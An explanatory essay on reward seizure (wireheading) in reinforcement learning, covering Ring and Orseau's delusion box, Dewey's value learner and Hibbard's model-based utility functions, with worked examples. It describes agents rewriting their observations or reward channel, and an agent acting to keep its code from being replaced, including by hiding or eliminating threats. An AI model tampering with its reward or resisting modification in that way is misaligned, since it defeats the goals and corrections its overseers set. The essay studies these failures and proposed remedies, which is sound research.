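# Model-Based Utility, Value Learning and Complex-Value Arguments as Answers to Reward Seizure

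## What is reward seizure, and who was trying to prevent it in 2011?

Reward seizure is a failure in which an artificial agent takes control of its own reward signal, so that the reward no longer depends on what the designers wanted. Most writers call it wireheading, a name that goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. It mainly concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by collecting as much numerical reward as it can. Designers tie the reward to a result they care about, such as a clean floor or a won game of chess, but a capable enough agent may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to achieve the result.

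Three writers offered answers to reward seizure in 2011 and 2012. Daniel Dewey wanted an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions and learns from experience which is right. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had proposed in 2001 building machines that value human happiness, and he now wanted the agent to compute utility from its learned model of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complex for any simple signal to convey. Dewey and Hibbard both used the notation of a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who gave the sharpest statement of the problem, also worked from that theory.

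### How an agent chooses its actions

In this theory, an agent is a system that acts on an environment and receives data from it. At each time step, the agent sends out one action and receives one observation. Its interaction history is the record of all its actions and observations up to a given time.

A utility function assigns every possible history a number, usually between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for better histories. The agent cannot be sure which history an action will lead to, so it compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of the possible histories weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one action leads to a history of utility 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a history of utility 0, while another is certain to lead to a history of utility 0.5. Their expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the first.

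Over many steps the rule is the same, except that the agent looks further ahead:

next action = argmaxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is the history so far, a is a possible action and o is a possible observation. The term ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing o if it takes action a after history h, and v(hao) is the value of the resulting history. That value is the utility of the history itself, with a weight that depends on how far ahead it lies, plus the value of the best action available from there. "Argmax" selects the action with the largest sum. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected future value, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards.

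The utility function, rather than the formula, determines the agent's goal. A reward maximizer's utility function is especially simple. Each observation contains ordinary information and a reward number, and the utility of a history is just the latest reward. The agent's final goal is therefore to maximize the total of a number that comes from outside it.

The 2011 papers start from AIXI, an ideal version of this agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in a 2005 book. AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as a candidate for the real one. Each candidate is a program, and a program of n bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI then discards every program whose output doesn't match what it observes. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recalls Hutter's two main results, that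 AIXI maximizes the expected value of its future history and that it is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study incomputable agents, which nobody can build, because only these are guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that helps in reasoning about the limits of computable agents. The guarantee also means that if the ideal reward maximizer seizes its reward, slow hardware and poor learning cannot be the cause, and a cleverer agent of the same kind will not fix the problem.

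### From the rat's lever to the delusion box

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation...* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiment behind the word "wireheading". According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was watching a rat roam an open area while a hand-held button sent quarter-second pulses of current into its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a pulse. Olds and Peter Milner later tested the effect in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever the animal can press. Their rats pressed it repeatedly when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts that the rats pressed at a rate comparable to that for natural rewards, and that the two men inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.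 Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on a 1956 article by Olds. Hibbard mentions rats that neglected to eat.

A rat's reward centers normally respond to food and other things that keep it alive. The lever stimulates those centers directly, without the food. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a formal device that gives an artificial agent the same opportunity by letting it rewrite its observations before it receives them. They split the environment into an inner environment (the world proper) and the box, which sits between that world and the agent's senses.

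1. The agent sends an action with two parts, an ordinary action and a small program d.
2. The inner environment receives the ordinary action and responds with an observation. It has no access to d.
3. The box runs d on that observation.
4. The agent receives the result, d(observation), in place of the original.

At the start, d changes nothing, so the agent sees the world as it is. The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts and has to discover this by exploring. P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns at any moment to the existence of a delusion box.

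For a reward maximizer the best use of the box is obvious: choose a d that replaces whatever reward comes in with 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau show when this pays by comparing two bounds. Let r be the average reward that the agent expects to earn without the box, a number below 1. Then

value of using the box ≥ P(DB) · 1

value of not using it ≤ r · P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The comparison deliberately favors honest work. In the first line, the agent gets no reward if it tries to use a box that doesn't exist. In the second, an agent that abstains gets perfect reward in every world without a box. But as P(DB) approaches 1, the first bound approaches 1 and the second approaches r, so using the box eventually has the higher expected reward unless the agent already earns perfect reward by honest work. The first bound exceeds the second when P(DB) > 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.5 on average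 by honest work will therefore use the box at the latest once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent.

The algebra is correct, but the argument depends on the premise that P(DB) gets high enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment sufficiently. Hibbard, restating the argument, says that exploration can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as one likes. But elsewhere in their paper, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that cares only about its own survival will, in some environments, stop exploring for good. They take the proof method from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI. A reward maximizer that never found the box would never use it, but a designer who relied on this would be hoping that a very capable agent stays ignorant of its own wiring.

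The box represents any physical shortcut of this kind. Ring and Orseau's example is an agent that reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward. They also mention a milder problem, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles. The robot exploits a badly chosen reward, but its reward signal still accurately reflects what it does. With the box, even a perfectly chosen reward would fail, because the number that reaches the agent no longer depends on the world.

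### Which agents use the box

Ring and Orseau give four kinds of agent access to the box. All four choose actions by the same rule and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations itself |
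| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it also uses the box, even when it thinks the box is less likely to exist. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal, so speed matters a great deal. Suppose the real route takes ten steps and five faked observations would satisfy the goal just as well. By Ring and Orseau's bound, the agent then uses the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 32 to the box's existence. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box once it puts more than half of its belief in environments that contain one, and from then on it feeds itself a sequence that it always predicts correctly.

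These two cases make the topic wider than reward. An agent can take over a reward signal only if it has one, but any agent whose utility depends only on what it observes is open to self-delusion, which means altering its own observations so that they look better than the world is. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's lever in the reinforcement-learning case, and a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents that have no reward. A reward maximizer need only overwrite one number and can still observe everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves and so can no longer see the world.

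Knowledge-seeking is the exception because the box can only return what the agent has programmed it to return. An agent that gains utility by eliminating wrong hypotheses about its environment learns nothing from a message it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for the optimal version of the agent, which already knows its true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hibbard objects that such an agent has a very specialized utility function, and he wanted a remedy that would work for the many kinds of agent that people might want to build.

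An agent that has seized its reward may still act to protect it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case they consider, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the box's output to zero. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to keep its code intact, because the box already supplies the maximum reward at every step and the agent can lose reward only if its code is replaced. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which they suggest it could get by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

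Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard accepts their conclusions about the first three agents but remarks that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He adds that the arguments hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so they do not depend on the peculiarities of AIXI. Later writers have tended to omit the caveat that the proofs are incomplete. For example, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" without qualification. According to LessWrong, an online forum with its own reference wiki, Yudkowsky had argued before this formal work that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

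### The papers of 2011 and 2012

Most of the writing was done within about a year by people who published alongside one another. A draft of Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, was online by April 2011, when Tyler (2011) posted a link to it in an internet discussion group. Curt Welch, a reader in the group, complained on 25 April that Dewey had written a paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning, but he agreed with Dewey that reward maximizers would wirehead.

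Google hosted the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, AGI-11, in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. dblp's *AGI 2011* lists Ring and Orseau's paper among the long papers and Dewey's and Yudkowsky's among the short ones, at six pages each. It gives Yudkowsky's title as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, while AGI-11's list of accepted papers still had *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Hibbard also had two short papers in the volume, one on measuring intelligence and one on societies of agents. According to AGI-11's *Prizes*, Orseau and Ring won the conference's $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for the delusion-box paper and a companion paper on agents that can modify themselves.

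Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* on 1 September 2011, less than four weeks after the conference closed. He said he meant to solve the problems raised by Ring and Orseau and by Dewey. The journal accepted the article on 25 April 2012 and published it that year. Soon afterwards, a footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cited Dewey alongside Ring and Orseau for the danger that a reward maximizer will hijack its reward, and Dewey alongside Hibbard for the alternative, a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs".

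## How does Dewey's agent decide what to value?

Dewey's agent weights each utility function in its pool by the evidence in its interaction history and chooses actions using the weighted average. *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey's short paper on this agent, starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on. Dewey reasons that the fate of human values after such a process would depend on the resulting machines' goals, so he looks for a goal that stays safe as a machine's intelligence grows. He rejects reward, then considers a single utility function written in advance, and finally arrives at the pool.

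### A machine that the world can alter

Much of the framework comes from Nick Hay, who had developed a general theory of utility-maximizing agents at the University of Auckland. *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005) describes an agent as a system isolated from its environment except for a channel for inputs and outputs. Nothing outside can damage or rewrite such an agent, because it is only a mathematical function from histories to actions.

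Dewey adds what he calls an agent implementation, a physical machine that computes the agent's function as long as nothing interferes with it. The machine stores its history in memory, runs a program on that history, outputs an action and records the next observation. A fire, an engineer or the machine itself could change any of those parts.

He needs the concept because reward seizure is a physical act. Unlike a mathematical function, a built agent has a reward channel made of hardware, and that hardware is part of the world the agent acts on. A machine meant to repair and improve itself will also have to know about its own parts.

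The agent implementation seems to have been a late addition to the paper. One reader of the April 2011 draft complained that an agent based on AIXI does not model itself as part of the universe it acts on, so it might destroy its own hardware by accident. A newer version added the agent implementation, apparently to deal with this. A reader who noticed the change said he could not check whether it worked, because Dewey had left the agent's probability function undefined. This objection is fair, because the designers can see from Dewey's definition that the world can alter the machine, but whether the machine's own predictions allow for this depends on the undefined function.

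### The case against reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner's final goal is reward, so human goals are, in Dewey's terms, only instrumental to reward. If people reward the agent for clean floors, it has a reason to break the link between clean floors and reward whenever it could get more reward that way. A more intelligent agent is better at finding ways to do this.

Suppose a cleaning robot has ten steps left and earns an average reward of 0.7 per step by cleaning, for a total of 7. It could instead use some of those steps to rewire its reward channel, earning nothing until it finishes and then 1 per step. A clumsy robot that needs five steps to rewire the channel would end up with 5, so it keeps cleaning, while a more skillful one that needs only two would end up with 8, so it rewires. Both robots have the same goal, and the clumsy one looks obedient only because rewiring would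 take it too long. Testing weak versions of such an agent would therefore reveal little about a strong one.

Hay had made part of this case in 2005. He argued that reward works only if the environment has a "robust structure binding reward signals to things we care about", and he compared reinforcement learning to controlling a drug addict's supply. In his view, an agent that maximized reward would not be optimal by human standards even if it knew its environment perfectly. Dewey added the claim that the problem grows with intelligence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, later accepted the same diagnosis, even though Hutter had invented AIXI. All of them assume that the finished agent has reward as its final goal.

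In the April draft, this argument was in an appendix called "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". In that draft's abstract, Dewey promised a survey of several designs based on AIXI but didn't use the words "reinforcement learning", an omission Curt Welch complained about. After the conference accepted the paper, Dewey had to cut four pages. In the published abstract, he dropped the survey, criticized reinforcement learning by name and warned that machines based on it "will often work at cross-purposes to us". Dewey had read Welch's complaint, which may have influenced the change.

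Dewey reported after the conference that most of the people he talked to understood why powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly, but almost none thought the problem was urgent or solvable. Some told him that their own systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness. This is a weak answer because an agent that can seize one signal can presumably seize several.

### Three rules for choosing an action

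Dewey compares a reward maximizer, an observation-utility maximizer and a value learner by changing one part of a single formula.

Reward maximizer: next action = argmaxₐ Σ P(H | ha) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

Observation-utility maximizer: next action = argmaxₐ Σ P(H | ha) · U(H)

Value learner: next action = argmaxₐ Σ P(H | ha) · Σᵤ U(H) · P(U | H)

As before, h is the history so far and a is a possible action. H is a complete history that begins with h and a and runs to the last step of the agent's life, and Σ sums over all such histories. P(H | ha) is the probability that H will occur if the agent now does a. This probability covers the agent's later actions as well as the world's responses, which suits a machine that might not keep running the same program.

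The reward maximizer scores each complete history H by adding its rewards from the present step k to the last step m. The observation-utility maximizer replaces that sum with U(H), where U is an observation-utility function that assigns an expected utility to the whole history. The value learner uses a pool of possible utility functions. It weights each function's score U(H) by P(U | H), the probability that U is the right function given everything in H, and adds the weighted scores to get Σᵤ U(H)P(U | H).

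Two readers of the draft denied that replacing the rewards with U(H) changed anything. Hibbard argued on a mailing list that one could turn any observation-utility maximizer into a reward maximizer. The reward would be zero at every step before the last, and at the last step it would equal the utility that the observation-utility maximizer would assign. The two agents would then behave identically, so Dewey's objections to reward maximizers should apply to both. Dewey answered that rewards come from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so an agent whose reward is defined by an equation is not a reward maximizer.

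Hibbard was right that the two formulas select the same actions. But as Dewey replied, reward seizure depends on where the number being maximized comes from. An observation-utility maximizer calculates U(H) while comparing possible futures, so there is no later signal for it to capture. If somebody built Hibbard's version, with a real device that delivered the final reward, the agent would have a reason to capture the device.

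In the discussion that Tim Tyler had started, Welch argued that any machine that maximizes a calculated value must contain hardware that calculates it, so it can always be described as two machines, one that assigns value and one that tries to maximize it. He thought this held whether the designer counted the calculating hardware as part of the agent or part of the environment. Dewey replied that a reward maximizer tries to increase what its rewarder will output in the future, while his agent judges the future by its current utility function and so has no reason to alter that function. Tyler thought that putting the calculation inside the agent made some difference, because the designer could then build in the goal directly instead of leaving the agent to guess it from a reward signal. But he still expected such machines to wirehead unless their designers took special care.

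### What a properly designed utility function must do

With the reward gone, the safety of the agent depends on U. Hay's version of the formula shows how much work U has to do, because he writes out the steps that Dewey combines:

expected utility of H = Σₑ U(e) · P(e | H)

Here e is an "effect", Hay's word for whatever people care about, such as the temperature of a room or the state of the universe over the next few years. U(e) is how much they want it, and P(e | H) is the probability that e really happened, given the complete history. Dewey's U(H) stands for the whole sum, which is why he defines it as an *expected* utility. He apparently still kept the two parts separate in the April draft, since Hibbard's restatement of its equation has a utility for each outcome and another probability connecting outcomes to histories. The published rule is shorter, but its U has to include the inference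 from the history to what happened.

Dewey sets four requirements for a properly designed U. It must use the whole history, not just the latest observation. It must estimate how reliable the agent's sensors are and infer events that happen far from them. It must also distinguish between any two outcomes that humans value differently.

Hay's thermostat example shows what happens without a check on the sensors. At each step, the thermostat loses utility equal to the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the target. Hay assumes for simplicity that its thermometer is perfect. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 15, so the correct score is −25 per step. If the agent can warm the thermometer itself to 20 degrees, the score rises to 0, the maximum, while the room stays cold. A properly designed U would have to detect from earlier events that something was heating the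 thermometer, still estimate the room at about 15 degrees, and keep the score near −25.

In another of Hay's examples, an agent values things it cannot see. The example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Certain small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The agent can see and change only part of the grid, but its utility is the number of gliders on all of it. Its best plan may be to send gliders past the edge of its view, because it can predict that they will keep going even though it will never see them again.

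This example bears on Tyler's objection to Dewey's use of the word "observation", which he thought was given unwarranted stress. He said a utility function should be able to depend on the agent's internal state as well as its expected sensory inputs, and that the word suggested there might be some way to maximize the unobserved, "which there isn't". He later asked how one would tell a system to maximize temperature itself rather than a stand-in for temperature or the perception of it. Another reader answered that an agent can understand that being deceived does not improve the state of the universe. Tyler conceded that this was possible, but wanted mathematics to show that the agent would still believe this after learning in detail how it works.

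Tyler was right that U depends only on what the agent has done and received. If two different worlds would produce the same history, U must give them the same score, even if people would greatly prefer one of them. But the agent can still pursue more than observations, as Hay's agent does when it acts for the sake of gliders it will never see. How well it does so depends on P(e | H), which Dewey moved inside U. Dewey kept the disputed word "observation" in the published paper, where the draft's "O-maximizer" became the "observation-utility maximizer".

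### Why tampering with sensors is supposed to fail

An agent without a reward signal might still fake its observations. One reader of the draft imagined it putting a video screen in front of its cameras and playing whatever scored highest. Dewey argues in a footnote that tampering with sensors leaves traces in the interaction history. A properly designed U uses those traces to discount observations from the compromised sensors, so the faked observations earn no credit. The agent predicts the low score and therefore leaves its sensors alone.

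The history does contain evidence of tampering that U can use, because it includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent puts up the screen, the history records the commands to its arms, even if every later picture looks perfect. The same holds for Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the program d is part of the agent's action. A utility function based only on observations could not use this evidence.

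But a record of the commands is useful only if U can identify them as tampering. From a string of motor commands, U has to infer that the agent has put a screen in front of its cameras and that the images are now worthless. It has to do the same for every method of tampering that a very intelligent agent might discover, including methods its designers never thought of. U could contain its own procedure for learning from the history, but that procedure would have to withstand an agent that searches all possible futures for the ones U scores highest. If the procedure misclassifies even one kind of tampering, the agent has a reason to tamper in that way.

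Hay had noticed that such mistakes are hard to correct. An agent can test its predictions of the next observation at every step and learn from its errors, but it usually cannot test its estimate of P(e | H) this way because it does not observe e directly. Reinforcement learning is the exception, because e is the reward, which the agent observes. Without reward, the agent therefore loses an easy way to check whether it has understood its goal.

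A later result shows that knowing a suitable function exists helps little. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) claims that if some fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) reliably does the task, then there is a reward function, dependent on the full history, that avoids input tampering. That function gives reward for as long as the agent has followed the policy. The paper calls this "perhaps impractical". A designer who could write down the policy could build a machine that follows it, and would not need the reward function.

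Dewey's draft contained nearly the same construction. For any agent A, it defined a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which every action is the one A would have chosen, and 0 to all others. An agent that maximizes this function behaves exactly like A. Dewey concluded that observation-utility maximizers have no characteristic behavior in common, because every agent can be written as one. A reader objected that the utility function is redundant, since the new agent has to simulate A to choose its actions. The published paper omits the construction, but the conclusion still matters. A reward maximizer is itself an observation-utility maximizer whose U adds up rewards, so adopting Dewey's formula rules out nothing until someone specifies U.

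*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more favorable assessment, saying that a reward-seeking agent keeps working against each strategy for stopping it from wireheading, whereas with observation-utility agents "the problem vanishes". That is reasonable for the reward signal, since the new agent does not try to maximize one. For the sensors, Dewey's footnote makes the outcome conditional on being "properly designed", and he does not show how to meet that condition.

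### A pool of utility functions

Nobody knows how to write such a U by hand for everything people care about. Dewey's conclusion quotes Hutter's statement in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the difficulty in building useful AI is that, except in special cases, "we know neither the utility function nor the environment" in advance. Hutter offers AIXI as the solution, using reward to specify what the agent should do. Dewey agrees about the problem but rejects reward as the solution. Hay had already suggested designing agents that learn our utility function and had listed a formal statement of that problem as further work, which Dewey attempts with the value learner.

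*Value learners & wireheading*, a later analysis of Dewey's equations, illustrates the rule with a drone that has to bring a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The pool has two utility functions, one that values delivery to each place. Suppose each function starts with probability 0.5, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out the customer's location reduces utility by 0.1. A drone that doesn't ask has an expected utility of 0.5, while one that asks and then goes to the right place gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

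If the drone judged the plan by its present weights, it would never ask. With both functions at 0.5, either destination is worth 0.5, and asking first lowers this to 0.4. Dewey's rule instead uses P(U | H), the weights that the agent will have at the end of the complete history H. Since H includes the answer to the question, the right function then has all the weight. The value learner therefore has a reason to find out what it should value before it acts.

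According to the same analysis, the pool adds nothing new mathematically. For any complete history H, the sum Σᵤ U(H) · P(U | H) is a single number, so it is just another utility function of the history. Every value learner is therefore also an observation-utility maximizer, but the designer now chooses a set of candidate functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each, instead of writing the final function directly. According to the April abstract, this was "in some ways less demanding" than the alternatives. Tyler agreed that learning the utility function had benefits, but thought it brought back some of the problems of a reinforcement learner. The evidence has to reach the agent through its observations, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when an agent that learns its values has a motive to influence what it learns.

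The rule is also not something a computer could run as it stands. Welch objected that no machine could look through all possible futures in a world that contains other machines as complex as itself. *Value learners & wireheading* finds that the design's good properties are hard to preserve when it is simplified, for instance by having the agent look only a limited number of steps ahead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the ideal theory further by extending AIXI from sums of rewards to other utility functions, and it proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous one. This gives the step from reward to U(H) a firmer mathematical basis but leaves the choice of U to the user.

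Dewey presents the value learner as a framework. He doesn't specify which utility functions belong in the pool or how to calculate P(U | H), and he acknowledges that both choices are crucial and hard. If no function in the pool matches human values, the agent can't learn those values from any amount of evidence. If P(U | H) treats the wrong things as evidence, the agent will confidently learn the wrong goal. One reader of the draft saw these omissions as an example of a common failing in AI design, where the difficulties of an approach are hidden in parts to be filled in later.

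Welch, who thought value learning was the most important idea in the paper, proposed a way to supply the evidence. Sensors in people's brains would detect their reward signals and broadcast them to robots, which would try to maximize some combined measure of everyone's reward. But he saw that the robots could wirehead by blocking the human signals or sending themselves fake ones, so someone would have to find a way to protect the broadcast from the robots.

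## How does Hibbard's model-based utility function work?

Hibbard's agent learns a model of its environment from its interaction history, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model, including parts it can't observe. Dewey had left it to the designer to write a utility function that could infer from a history what had really happened. In Hibbard's design, a learning algorithm makes this inference in a separate step, so the designer only has to specify which features of the world matter.

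Hibbard takes the idea from his own motives. While he writes, his dogs are out of sight. He believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting, so he judges them to be reasonably happy. He is judging the dogs in his mental model, which he built from past observations. Because he cares about their well-being, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would leave him wrong about them. Watching a film isn't such a delusion, because he knows films are make-believe and what he sees changes only his model of a fictional world.

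### From a history to a utility

The first step is to choose a model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable one:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here q is a candidate program, and P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h, given the agent's actions. As in AIXI, the starting weight ρ(q) halves with every extra bit of length. Unlike AIXI's programs, these can contain chance events, so a single program can describe a random world that would otherwise take a distribution of deterministic programs. Hibbard recommends two standard kinds, Markov decision processes and dynamic Bayesian networks. A dynamic Bayesian network is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its next value from the current ones, sometimes with an element of chance.

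In Hibbard's illustration, a program produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives the same sequence a probability of 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, it starts with twice the weight, so the agent prefers it. After thirty repetitions of the same three observations, the first program gives the full sequence about 2.04 times the probability that the coin program does, just enough to outweigh the coin program's doubled starting weight.

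The second step is to calculate utility from the chosen model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the chosen program and z is a hidden state history, one possible sequence of the model's internal states. The function u_q(h, z) gives the utility of h if z is what happened. The agent doesn't know which z is right, so it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability given h.

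Suppose Hibbard's model gives a 0.8 chance that the dogs are resting, which has a utility of 0.8, and a 0.2 chance that they are in trouble, which has a utility of 0.2. He would hear nothing 90 percent of the time if they were resting and 40 percent of the time if they were in trouble. If he listens and hears nothing, the chance that they are resting rises to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.9, and his utility is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

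Now suppose he puts in earplugs first. He again hears nothing, but the silence is no longer evidence that the dogs are resting, because he would hear nothing either way. The probability that they are resting stays at 0.8, and his utility is 0.68. The model gives different probabilities after the two silences because the history includes his actions as well as his observations. Someone who valued silence itself would get the same utility from earplugs as from contented dogs.

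No known algorithm finds the best program λ(h). Hibbard suggests searching a limited set, such as programs no longer than the history, or using existing approximate methods for learning networks. He proves that the utility function is then computable in a finite number of steps, provided that the procedure connecting the goal to the model always halts. He concedes that even these approximations need too much computing power for an agent in the real world.

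### Stating a goal before the agent knows the world

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent starts learning the model that the function refers to. How serious this problem is depends on what the designer already knows about the environment, and Hibbard separates three cases. In a game such as chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility function in advance. In the physical world, the designer knows a good deal, but the world is too complex and changeable to model by hand. If the designer knows nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible.

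Hibbard replies that the last case defeats other designs too. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a good function of observations either. Leaving the environment to supply rewards doesn't avoid the problem, he says, because assuming that those rewards will accurately indicate what the agent should do amounts to knowing something significant about the environment.

For the physical world, the designer writes a specification that the agent must match to something in its model once it has learned one. A specification can include text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or mathematics. For a particular person, it might be a name and address, a physical description and some recordings. Others could describe a company's debts, a country's economic output or the concentration of a pollutant. In Hibbard's example of a complete goal, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy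 and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard does not describe the matching procedure, but he points to existing research on recognizing people and objects and assumes that the utility function includes suitable algorithms.

Until time step M, the agent uses a training utility function that makes it explore and learn. Hibbard (2014) says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that this could be the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. After step M, the agent matches the specification to its model and switches to its mature utility function. A designer may know from similar environments how long training should last, or the agent can set M itself by checking how well its model predicts. In many real settings, the agent should keep learning after step M, for instance by alternating between the two functions. If the specification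 matches nothing in the model, the agent either fails or keeps exploring for a match.

### First example: guessing a variable it can't see

Hibbard tests the design on two toy worlds made of true-or-false variables. The first has three state variables, s, r and v, which change at each step t as follows:

- sₜ is true if exactly one of rₜ₋₁ and vₜ₋₁ is true. With probability 0.01, the result flips.
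- rₜ = sₜ₋₁
- vₜ = rₜ₋₁

The agent has two observations, o and p. Normally o shows the environment variable s and p shows v, while a third variable, r, stays hidden. The agent also controls four action variables, a, b, c and d. If it sets b to true, o shows c and p shows d, so the agent sees whatever it has chosen to see. Together, b, c and d form a simple delusion box. The agent uses a to guess r, and the specification gives a utility of 1 when a equals r, the environment variable that neither observation shows, and 0 otherwise.

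The agent first has to discover that a third variable exists. Without flips, the pair (o, p) repeats a seven-step sequence. (true, false) is followed by (false, false) at one point and by (true, true) at another, so the current pair isn't enough to predict the next one. If the agent sets b to true for a few steps and then releases it, the sequence usually resumes at the right place, as if it had been running all along, so something other than the two observations must be storing the position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

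He calls this part of the case an argument, and it leaves room for bad luck. The random flips might happen to coincide with certain actions, in which case the agent could learn a false rule connecting the two. With a long training period this is very unlikely. Once the agent has the right model, the specification matches r and its utility becomes

u(h) = P(rₜ = true | h, q) if a is true, or P(rₜ = false | h, q) if a is false

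If the agent has no idea what r is, both probabilities are 0.5, and so is its utility whatever it guesses. It can do better only by estimating r more accurately. An agent that keeps watching can do this perfectly, because r is a copy of the previous value of s, which it has just seen. Its utility is therefore 1 at every step. (Hibbard's 2014 book gives 0.99, but the book's equations for r are the same and also lead to 1.)

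If the agent blinds itself, it has to work out s from its last observations, and random flips gradually spoil the estimate. Let A be the probability that an estimate is right. One more flip chance changes A to 0.99A + 0.01(1 − A), which is 0.98A + 0.01. The estimate's advantage over a coin toss, A − 0.5, therefore shrinks by 2 percent each time. After n independent flip chances have entered an estimate that started out certain, its accuracy is

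(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2

The number n of flip chances that affect the estimate grows more slowly than the number of blind steps. This is because each new s depends on the values of s two and three steps earlier, so an old flip sometimes reaches the new s through both values and cancels out. Over seven blind steps, n is only four.

| Observations of s missed in a row | Flip chances in the estimate (n) | Accuracy |
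|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 96.1% |
| 70 | 40 | 72.3% |
| 175 | 100 | 56.6% |

Even one missed observation therefore slightly lowers the agent's utility at the next step, and permanent blindness lowers it toward 0.5. Setting b to true has no offsetting benefit, because the false observations don't change r. Hibbard concludes in Proposition 3 that the agent with this model and utility function will never set b to true.

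Hibbard points out that this result does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their agents that used the delusion box had utility functions based only on observations, while his agent's utility function also depends on the agent's actions.

### Second example: predicting a variable it can see

In Hibbard's second world, the specification refers to a variable that the agent can see. This addresses the possibility that the first agent stays honest only because its goal concerns something its observations never show. The world again has three state variables, but the agent has a single observation, o, which normally shows s but shows c if the agent sets b to true. The agent earns 1 when its guess a at one step equals s at the next step, and 0 otherwise.

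The variables r and v act as a clock with four positions. Whenever both are false, the next value of s is the result of a fair coin toss, and at the other three positions s keeps its value. An agent that watches s and has learned the clock can predict the next value with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

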